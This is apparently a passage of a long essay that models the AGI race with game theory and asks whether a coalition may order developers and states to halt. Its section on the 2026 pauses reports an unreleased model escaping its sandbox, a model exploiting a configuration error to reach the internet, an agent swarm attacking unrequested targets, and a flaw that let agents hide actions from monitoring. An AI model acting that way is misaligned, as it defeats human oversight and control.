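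The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one numerical example, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard rate (roughly, the chance of disaster per unit of time) is below 0.5, pacing cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both stable. Above 1, pacing is stable and a general race is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does. Faster progress on safety lowers both thresholds.

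In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down on its own. In an example with a hazard rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396, and one that races straight away gets 0.3448. This difference of less than 2% is enough to keep the race going.

In this version of the model, firms that start level at the safety threshold can keep pacing whenever both prefer it to racing, so they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. In the one-shot game, a firm that cheats wins before its rival can react, but here the rival sees the cheating at once and races too, so cheating only starts the race that both wanted to avoid.

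A firm that can hide its progress for a time is again tempted to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate risks, pacing lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. For a rough idea of how soon, suppose that in the worked dilemma a cheat earns at a rate of 90 until its rival notices and 42 afterwards. If it gets through a fraction *x* of the race unnoticed, cheating is worth 42 + 48*x*, which exceeds the 50 from a halt when *x* is above one sixth. An inspector who always caught cheats earlier than that would turn the dilemma into an assurance game without fining anyone. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as the non-profit METR, could help rivals find out sooner. These evaluators would only report what they find, so they would not need a right to command.

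Knowing that a rival has kept to a limit can slow a race, but knowing how strong the rival is can speed it up. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In their example with two teams, the risk of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Their teams choose once and cannot respond to cheating, so the model does not show what happens when teams can check whether a rival has kept to a limit. Inspectors who visit a data centre may learn both whether a company has complied and how close it is to AGI, so an actor has reason to publish the first and keep quiet about the second.

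Each firm also needs to believe that the other will respond sensibly to what it sees. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which Fudenberg also wrote with Koh, a firm that stops can never restart, and trust means confidence that the other firm is rational. With low trust, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A credible announcement would help most at the intermediate level, where either outcome is possible.

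Inspection may fail towards the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect a loss, because the winner takes nearly everything and coming second would be even worse. In this model, verification slows the race during development but adds instability in the final "breakout" stage. If the last step to AGI takes a week and inspectors need a month to notice it, developers face the same dilemma again, even if the halt has worked well until then.

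Even if every company trusted that its rivals would halt, some reasons to hurry would remain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience for profits, the part of the danger that falls on others, and competition with rivals. An assurance that rivals will stop most directly reduces the pressure from competition. A company that was impatient for profits, or indifferent to the danger to others, would have much the same reason to hurry if it had no rivals.

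### More players, imperfect inspection and different halts

Developers find it harder to trust that a halt will hold when there are many of them. Suppose that a halt fails if anyone breaks it, that the payoffs are the same as in the worked assurance game, and that each developer thinks every other is 90% likely to comply, independently of the rest. A developer with one rival is 90% confident that the halt will hold, so it stops. With seven rivals, its confidence falls to 0.9^7, or about 48%, so it races, even though it trusts each rival as much as before. This calculation overstates the difficulty if some developers are too far behind to matter, or if one public order makes them all more likely to comply together.

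More competitors can also make a race more dangerous. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms devote less of them to safety and more to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. An actor could therefore do some good by merging projects, even if it could not stop them.

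Imperfect inspection also makes penalties less effective. In the worked dilemma, the expected penalty for racing must exceed 40 to deter a developer. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 80. If they catch a tenth, it has to be above 400, which is more than four times the value of winning and more than most companies could pay. In the assurance game, inspectors only have to convince each developer that the other is more likely than not to comply.

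States may resist the inspections themselves. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often also reveals military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to defeat any treaty covering AI in general, since military and civilian AI look alike and both are widely used. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because building it would require enormous data centres that outsiders can see. They concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make such a project harder to detect.

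The worked model also has only one halt, worth 50 to each developer. Real halts could take many forms, and a limit on the size of training runs would hurt a company that relies on scale more than one that relies on clever algorithms. Suppose a halt in the assurance game is worth 55 to one developer and 45 to the other. The favoured developer will stop if it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to stop, but the other needs to be at least about 67% confident. If the halt were worth less than 40 to the less favoured developer, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would stop. Any split between 60–40 and 40–60 leaves both developers willing to stop if the other does, so each has a reason to hold out for the halt that suits it better.

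## What developers and governments say they want

A public order might be enough to stop conditional racers, but not free riders, who would cheat on a halt, or committed racers, who do not want a halt. During 2026 the largest AI companies and the American and Chinese governments all talked about the risks of AI, and two of the companies paused part of their work. Much of what they said and did is consistent with more than one kind of racer.

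### Telling the racers apart

A company's call for everyone to slow down is weaker evidence of what it wants than some of its other actions, because the company gives up nothing by making it. Conditional racers and free riders both have reason to make the call, since both prefer a general halt to a general race, and a committed racer might make it for the publicity.

| Move | Conditional racer | Free rider | Committed racer |
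|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for everyone to slow down | Likely | Likely | Possible, for publicity |
| Backs an enforceable law that binds everyone | Likely | Likely | Unlikely, unless the law hurts its rivals more |
| Lets outside inspectors in before its rivals do | Fairly likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Stops alone at a real cost | Possible, if it expects rivals to follow | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
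| Opposes a slowdown even if everyone joins | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |

A company that races only because its rivals do will continue if it expects them to continue, so its failure to stop unilaterally is not evidence against its claim to want a general halt. A company may also pause for its own reasons, such as to fix a security hole that it would have to fix even without rivals. A pause is good evidence that a company wants a general halt only if it sets the company back in the race and brings it few other benefits.

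### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of the leading laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), the signatories included chief scientists, co-founders and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. An employee's signature does not commit the employer, and a researcher may want a halt that her company's investors would reject.

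Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
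- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did. The second depends on other companies and the third on other governments.

Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI were among the leaders who said development needs to slow down, according to Huamani and Chan in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Huamani and Chan point out that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that the proposals depend on everyone acting together.

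Critics of the July statement had similarly complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. But a developer that races only because its rivals do has no reason to stop if they won't. A report summarised by Fudan University argues that a laboratory that halted alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so laboratories in several countries should suspend work together, with verification, though a laboratory that wanted to keep working while the others stopped could sign the same report.

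Anthropic's promises have the same ambiguity. In February 2026 it changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, so that pausing depends on its lead over competitors. That fits both a conditional racer that fears being overtaken and a free rider that will accept a pause as long as it stays in front. In June Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that Anthropic will never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival will always refuse. If so, the pledge will never be tested, and it cannot show whether Anthropic was sincere.

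### Slowing down is not stopping

Amodei does not want a complete halt. He wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely.

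The first of these reasons would no longer apply if the authoritarian states stopped too. The other two still would, and someone moved mainly by them would prefer a careful race to a general halt. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely, but that condition depends on the danger, not on what rivals do. He therefore looks like a conditional racer about how fast to go, but closer to a committed racer about whether to race at all.

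Amodei's proposal resembles "pacing" in Fudenberg and Koh's model. People disagree about how slow a safe pace would be. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that with the right choices people can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, a company that kept pace with safety would have to slow down so much that it would count as a halt.

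Companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle. Amodei has said that an agreement to pace development could breach antitrust law unless the government issues a narrow waiver. Plaintiffs have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Two American developers that would each slow down if the other did may therefore be unable to agree on a limit between themselves, even if they trust each other. This supports the claim that companies cannot halt development by themselves, although the government could remove the obstacle.

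### What the pauses cost

OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the second pause covered internal use of OpenAI's frontier models and reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI resumed both on 1 October, after tightening security and cutting off internet access.

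Both pauses followed failures of containment. Even a free rider would want to stop its agents from escaping, because it would bear much of the damage and the blame. So the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI fears some accidents, but weaker evidence that it would keep to a general halt. OpenAI did let outsiders examine its systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in them, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

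Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a repair. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it.

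The actual loss was probably smaller than that. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the delay but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and related work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. That is a further disadvantage in the race, but it should also make Anthropic's products more reliable.

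Tech Trenches doubts that Anthropic gave up much by delaying. Nobody outside the company saw the original date, Anthropic released new models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. The rise may have had little to do with the delay, because the shares were about to join several global indexes, which forces some funds to buy them. Still, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

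Anthropic wanted the delay so it could improve alignment and better protect its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. Even a free rider with little reason to lose six weeks for everyone's safety would have good reason to protect its lead from thieves.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often a selfish company would accept such a delay, as a rough calculation with invented percentages shows. Suppose an observer starts by thinking that Anthropic is equally likely to be a conditional racer or a free rider, and that a conditional racer would accept the delay 30% of the time. If a free rider would accept it only 10% of the time, then once Anthropic accepts, the observer should be 75% confident that it is a conditional racer. If a free rider would accept it 25% of the time, because it wants to protect its weights and loses little by waiting, the figure falls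 to about 55%.

Anthropic's new waiting period gives a better idea of what the company would do alone and with others. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable ones, though safety work is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it says it would accept if the law also bound its rivals. A conditional racer might well behave this way. A free rider would also support the law, but it would have less reason to start waiting before the law required it.

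A company may want such a law for other reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues that regulating laboratories with large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut others out. If he is right, even a company committed to racing might support the law.

OpenAI's latest statement sounds like a conditional racer's complaint. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". It proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and said developers could relax those limits as safeguards improve.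 It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

OpenAI also promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A free rider would be reluctant to give rivals such commercially sensitive information. But perplexity partly measures capability, and information about capability made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

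Google's behaviour is less informative about its motives. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was arranging its delay. A free rider, a committed racer, and a conditional racer that had never received a credible assurance that the others would stop would all have kept releasing models. SpaceXAI's motives are about as unclear, since Musk's support for slowing down did not commit the company to anything.

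### The American government

At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle SI", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general.) He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that people must manage its bad elements carefully.

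This is what a committed racer would say. Trump did not offer to slow down if China did, as a conditional racer might have, and he did not ask for a halt that a free rider could exploit. But one of his reasons does depend on rivals. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A halt that kept the United States in front would meet that objection, but not the objection that slowing down would waste a technology that is almost completely good.

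Export controls do not show whether a government is a free rider, a committed racer or a conditional racer. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping, his administration tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. A free rider would want to hold its rival back while it raced, but so would a committed racer, or a conditional racer that did not trust China to stop. Amodei himself wants to keep export controls while the United States and China negotiate.

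The White House accord of 29 September does not settle the matter either, because the companies that signed it can still race as fast as before. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia voluntarily committed to monitor models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to oversee the monitoring, admit an external assessor, and report the results to a board committee. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the 308-word document has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and that the companies had publicly asked for more.

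The accord may still make a slowdown easier. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the Center for AI Safety suggests that this could work as the antitrust waiver Amodei wanted. The text also leaves open the possibility of later laws. The administration published the accord, which suggests that it may oppose slowing down but not every restraint.

### China and the dialogue

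The American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council described the same arrangements under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government mentioned slowing down, and both would want a channel for reporting incidents even if they intended to keep racing, because an accident in one country's laboratory could affect the other.

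US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but that their interests would not always coincide. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but gave no details that would show whether either side had accepted a limit. The military agreement restricts how armies use AI, not how quickly anyone builds it, so a country determined to win the AGI race could comply without slowing down.

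China's public position is more favorable to cooperation. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. In July Xi had said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities.

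China gives up little by making these statements. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are as much as 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and the country that is behind usually gains when the leader slows down. Xi has also asked for wider access to AI more often than for restraint. He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", and a halt that froze the present ranking would preserve some of that inequality. China might therefore want a later halt, or one that limited the United States more. None of this shows whether China would stop building more powerful systems if the United States did.

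### Nobody has tested a rival's response

The most direct test would be for one party to stop publicly and verifiably, for long enough that others could respond. An actor that races only because others do would then slow down, while a free rider would use the time to get ahead. The pauses of 2026 fell far short of this test. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, so a rival that had paused to match it and relied on its announcements could have been the only one stopped for three weeks. Most of Google's autumn releases came before Amodei publicised Anthropic's delay, so they do not show how Google would respond to a pause it knew about.

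On this evidence, Anthropic is probably a conditional racer about slowing down, but its reasons for rejecting a complete stop depend only partly on its rivals. OpenAI may well be a conditional racer too, but its pauses are weaker evidence because it had escapes to deal with. Google, SpaceXAI and Meta could still be any of the three kinds. The American administration seems committed to racing, but its preference does not settle whether it has reason to race.

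China's preference is the hardest to judge, because the United States has never publicly offered it a joint halt. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. That would be risky for a country with a lead of less than a year, but China's response would reveal more about what it wants than another exchange of views.

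## Do parties that prefer racing have reason to stop?

Suppose a government would rather have everyone race than have everyone halt. When the coalition orders a halt, the government can answer that the coalition has solved a problem the government never had. Drivers want to avoid a collision, and even the two fishermen want the stock to recover, but this government wants everyone to race.

Raz would reply that authority serves people's reasons, not their preferences. A walker who badly wants to cross a frozen lake has reason to go round if the ice is thin, even if he believes it is thick. If he is pulling someone else's child on a sledge, the danger to the child gives him a further reason, which remains even if he learns how thin the ice is and decides that the short cut is worth the risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz takes a duty to be a categorical reason, one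 that applies to people whatever they want. A party that prefers racing can therefore have a duty to stop.

### What the reply costs

The argument from coordination is attractive partly because it seems to require no change in anyone's aims. If the parties already want a halt, the actor only has to help them reach it, and nobody has to settle how dangerous AGI is. A defender who appeals to reasons that a party denies having loses this advantage, because the argument then depends on a claim about the danger, which the defender has to prove.

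In the worked model, a developer does better in a general halt than in a general race when *r*, the risk of disaster if both developers race, is above one sixth (about 17%). A government that puts *r* at 5% and a coalition that puts it at 30% therefore disagree about whether a halt serves the government's reasons. The coalition cannot settle this disagreement by citing its authority, because its authority depends on whether a halt does serve those reasons.

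Being right may not be enough to give the coalition legitimate authority. Scherz's *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!* discusses the philosopher Fabienne Peter's distinction between theories that base legitimacy on facts about what people ought to do and theories that base it on justified beliefs about those facts. Peter places Raz in the second group, and thinks that on most political questions nobody's belief about what to do is sufficiently justified. She makes exceptions for decisions such as promoting slavery or genocide. A training run that most experts expected to kill everyone would presumably be another exception, but it is much less clear whether a run whose risk careful people put anywhere between 1% and 30% would be.

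The exact risk matters less if the developer's reasons include the harm to everyone else. Let *H* be the weight of that harm, on the scale where winning is worth 100. A general race is then worth 60(1 − *r*) − *Hr*, and a halt, worth 50, is better when *r* is above 10/(60 + *H*). If *H* is 0, the threshold is one sixth, as before. If *H* is 940, the threshold is 1%. The government and the coalition both estimate the risk at well above that, so they could agree that there is reason to halt while still disagreeing about the risk. But they would have to agree roughly about *H*, and a government that expects AGI to cure diseases will want to count the benefits to outsiders too.

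### The conditional racer

The normal justification thesis holds most easily for a party that would stop if its rivals did. It already wants what it has reason to want and lacks only confidence that the others will stop. Besson (2009) notes in *The Authority of International Law* that an authority people know they might coordinate around can itself change which course of action is best for each of them.

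But if reasons are facts, wanting a halt doesn't settle what a party has reason to do any more than wanting a race does. Suppose Southlab estimates the risk at 0.6 if one party races and 0.7 if both do, when the true risks are 0.02 and 0.05. On the true figures, a general race is worth 57 to Southlab and a general halt 50. A halt would not serve Southlab's reasons, so the coalition would have no authority over it on this ground, even if Southlab obeyed willingly. Basing legitimacy on justified belief avoids this result if Southlab had good evidence for its estimates. However, the defender cannot appeal to reasons for committed racers and go back to preferences for everyone else.

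### The free rider

A free rider has reason to want the coalition's scheme, but its own payoffs also give it reason to exempt itself. The order to stop binds it at the hidden site only if it has other reasons to stop. The obvious candidates are moral reasons concerning the people it endangers.

Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% if one developer races, and the harm to outsiders (*H*) counts for 300. The table gives one developer's payoffs with and without that harm, at two levels of *r*.

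| Risk if both race, and what counts | Races alone | Halts alone | Both race | Both halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, own payoffs only | 80 | 16 | 45 | 50 |
| 25%, with harm to outsiders | 20 | −44 | −30 | 50 |
| 50%, own payoffs only | 80 | 16 | 30 | 50 |
| 50%, with harm to outsiders | 20 | −44 | −120 | 50 |

Judged by its own payoffs alone, the developer does better by racing whatever its rival does. Once harm to outsiders counts too, it ought to halt if the rival halts. If the rival races, what the developer ought to do depends on how much danger it would add by joining. If joining raises the risk only from 20% to 25%, stopping alone protects outsiders very little, and the developer has slightly more reason to race than to halt. With those risks, it ought to halt if it thinks the rival is at least 32% likely to halt. Although the developer prefers to free ride, its reasons are those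 of a conditional racer, so a credible order can give it a duty to halt even at the hidden site.

When joining the race raises the risk from 20% to 50%, the developer ought to stop even if its rival carries on. Racing is then reckless, and it breaches the kind of duty that Raz said doesn't depend on what other people do. The order might still satisfy the normal justification thesis, because a company biased by the prize may do better to obey than to trust its own judgment, but the order's authority would then rest on that bias rather than on the need for coordination.

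The coordination argument therefore applies to free riders only if *H* is between 150 and 580, assuming the lower risk. Below 150, the developer still has more reason to cheat on a halt, and above 580 it ought to stop whatever anyone else does. Most people would put human extinction far above 580. If *H* is 10,000, the order creates a duty through coordination only if the developer would add less than about a third of a percentage point to the risk by joining the race. A developer that claims to add that little, perhaps because its rivals would be just as reckless without it, concedes that the order binds it.

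Fairness gives the free rider another reason to stop. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker, and he denied that someone who had merely enjoyed the programmes was obliged to take a turn. Many philosophers conclude that people must in some sense accept a benefit before they owe anything for it. The free rider has accepted the benefit of its rivals' restraint, because it called for a halt and its plan depends on its rivals keeping to it.

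### The mistaken racer and the gambler

Committed racers may prefer the race because they underestimate the danger or because they accept it. A developer might put *r* at 5% when it is 30%. A general race is worth 42 to that developer at the true figure, and a general halt is worth 50. Its own values therefore give it reason to want the halt, even though it prefers the race.

The coalition's claim to authority over this developer has to begin with expertise. Even if the developer recognises that expertise, correcting its mistake may only turn it from a committed racer into a free rider. If the risk is 10% when one developer races and 30% when two do, it would still want to cheat on a halt.

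The gambler agrees that *r* is 30% but values winning at 300 instead of 100. If the gambler is equally likely to win or lose the race, a safe finish is worth 160 to it on average. The general race is then worth 112, more than twice as much as the halt. New evidence about AI will not change the gambler's mind unless it shows that the risk is much higher. Raz would have to argue that the gambler overvalues the prize or owes something to the people it puts at risk.

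The second argument is safer. Scherz imagines being stranded alone on an island where loudspeakers issue well-informed commands. Someone there would do no wrong by ignoring them, however good the advice, and she concludes that reasons concerning only oneself cannot ground authority without some form of authorisation. Raz's condition that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well may give the same answer. Scherz objects, though, that it does not specify which matters those are. If AGI could kill only the people who built it, the gambler could claim the same freedom to risk death that a mountaineer has.

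Parties that prefer racing cannot justify the risk to others just by saying that everyone would share the benefits of AGI. A surgeon has no right to operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if she expects the operation to save him. Governments do build roads that will certainly kill some people, without asking each victim first. This differs from the surgeon's case partly because a political process accepted the risk on behalf of those who bear it. A company's managers have no such process to authorize them. An elected government has one for its own citizens but not for foreigners, who would die in the same disaster.

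If that is right, the gambler ought to stop whether or not it is ordered to, and coordination does not explain why. But an order may still be needed to define what counts as stopping. Philosophers who justify the state by its functions hold that people must treat one another justly, and that the state's laws on property and contract settle what this requires in practice. Similarly, a public limit can settle what counts as exposing strangers to undue risk, and the gambler may have a duty to accept that limit even though it already had a duty to stop gambling.

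### A state that races to protect its citizens

Some governments race mainly because they fear what a rival would do with AGI. Whether such a government has reason to stop depends on whose reasons count as the state's. Besson recalls that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart noticed a similar problem about whose moral convictions belong to a state, but set it aside.

Scherz compares several views of where a state's reasons come from. If the state is an institution that exists to serve its citizens, its reasons come from theirs. If it is its citizens, it has whatever reasons they have, including duties to people abroad. If it is a people acting as one body, it may also have interests of its own, such as national wealth, but it still has duties to other peoples. On all of these views, a minister's wish to be first counts for little unless the citizens have reason to share it.

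The citizens have reason to avoid both domination by a foreign power and death caused by a laboratory in their own country. In the worked assurance game, the risk of catastrophe is 60% if one party races and 70% if both do. If a rival's safe win would mean subjugation, worth −100 instead of 20, halting is better only if the rival is at least 80% likely to halt, compared with 50% before. A general halt is still worth 50, and a general race is worth 0. A government acting for these citizens has the reasons of a conditional racer that needs a great deal of reassurance, even if it sounds like a committed racer.

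Other governments may want superiority as well as safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions* describes the simplest form of realism in international relations as the view that states care about having more power than other states, not about how well off they are. This view may explain why a government refuses a halt, but it poorly describes what the citizens have reason to want. A disaster that killed half the population of each of two equally strong countries would put neither ahead, but the citizens of both would have strong reason to prevent it.

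Scherz allows states a sphere of free choice, including whether to sign a bilateral trade treaty, but excludes matters such as peace and climate change, where one state's choice endangers the autonomy of people elsewhere. The AGI race is also such a matter. According to Besson's *Sovereignty International Law and Democracy*, Jeremy Waldron goes further and denies that a state's freedom deserves the kind of respect that a person's autonomy does. Both arguments weaken a government's claim that its AI policy is its own affair, but as Scherz points out, showing that a state has no immunity does not show that a particular institution has authority over it.

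A refusal to join does not settle the matter either. Besson denies that consent makes international law legitimate, and argues that consent matters because democratic states reasonably disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related principle from Thomas Christiano, that a refusal deserves respect if it comes from reasonable disagreement but not if its grounds are unreasonable. A government that has studied the evidence and puts the risk at 2% might have a reasonable objection to the halt, but one that refused to look at the evidence would not.

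Scherz adopts Christiano's idea that a state which stays out of an institution with a morally urgent aim must show how it serves that aim in another way. On climate change, it could point to its own emissions cuts. A state that rejected the coalition's halt could point to a lower limit of its own, but this would help only if its rivals could check that it was complying.

A state with the best safety record might ask for an exemption, much as Raz exempts the greatest expert on pharmaceuticals. John Tasioulas, who applies Raz's theory to international law, rejects a similar claim made on behalf of the United States. In a passage that Scherz quotes, he argues that states have reason to respect other peoples' self-determination, and that it is hard to see how they could do so without legal norms that bind everyone. The case against an exemption is stronger for a halt to the AGI race, because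 if the safest state carried on, the others would have to trust it with a decisive lead, and some of them would start racing again.

### What would have to come with a halt

Finnis has another answer for a party that would prefer no scheme at all. As with the farmer, he looks beyond the single scheme, so that people can weigh their burdens under it against benefits they receive elsewhere. But an order that only stops the work gives a committed racer no benefit to weigh against the burden of stopping.

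The coalition could offer developers a package of benefits for halting, such as a share in the profits from systems that everyone agrees are safe, or payment for idle data centres. At the lowest risks in the worked model, a developer gets 57 from a general race and 50 from a general halt, so a package worth 10 would make it prefer the halt. But it would get 98 by racing alone, so it would still want to free ride, racing while the others halted. If the coalition relied on withdrawing the package from cheats, and always caught them, the package would have to be worth more than 48. Finnis would expect fairness to stop a developer from cheating even for a smaller package, because a developer that takes the 10 in return for others' trust can see that it ought not to cheat them.

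Money would do little to reassure a government that fears subjugation. It needs a security guarantee, such as a promise by the coalition's members to defend it if a rival breaks the halt. If the guarantee raised the value it places on a rival's safe win back to 20, the government would need to be only 50% confident that the rival would keep the halt, instead of 80%.

How the coalition offers these things also matters. If it bought off the most stubborn company in a private deal, the company's duty would come from its own agreement, not from the coalition's authority. Other companies would then have a reason to threaten to race. A published rule that compensated everyone for similar losses would give them less reason to do so and would be closer to what Finnis has in mind. He thinks the farmer values a fair method of relating burdens to benefits among many people over a long time, and that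 only a legal order can promise one.

On Raz's theory, the coalition had authority only over the halt and its upkeep. To offer a committed racer the same kind of reason the farmer has, it would need to decide many other questions, so that a party that lost on one could expect to win on another. A coalition that shared out profits, guaranteed borders and enforced contracts might deserve more loyalty, but it would be much harder to justify as a coordinator of one dangerous technology.

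The committed racer may still refuse the package and say it owes nothing for benefits it never accepted. Defenders of the fairness argument reply that acceptance does not matter when a benefit, such as basic order, is indispensable to a satisfactory life. If the danger is real, protection from a lethal accident would also qualify.

A racer that wants AGI to cure diseases has a better objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that fairness condemns only people who keep the benefits of cooperation for themselves. On that view, someone who gives her tax money to Oxfam instead of the state does not treat other taxpayers unfairly. The racer could say that it too is diverting its contribution to an urgent cause. But the tax system still works without the donor's money, whereas a single developer that keeps racing might defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint.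 The others would then have a more serious complaint than unfairness.

### One holdout

Suppose fourteen of fifteen developers have reason to follow the coalition and the fifteenth does not. Even if the fourteen halt, the halt may fail completely, because one dangerous system could be enough for a disaster. With pollution, by contrast, the river is mostly clean if fourteen of fifteen factories stop dumping waste. The coalition's authority over the other fourteen developers is also at risk, since the conditional racers among them have reason to halt only if the fifteenth stops too.

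The coalition may be entitled to stop the holdout without having authority over it. Raz imagines a law that only forbids murder, child neglect and similar wrongs. It threatens people who deny they have these duties, which assures everyone else that nobody will exploit them. Raz says that one can "threaten and penalize people without having authority over them", and that hired staff could do this under contract. By the same reasoning, the coalition could have its engineers switch off the holdout's data centre without having authority over the holdout.

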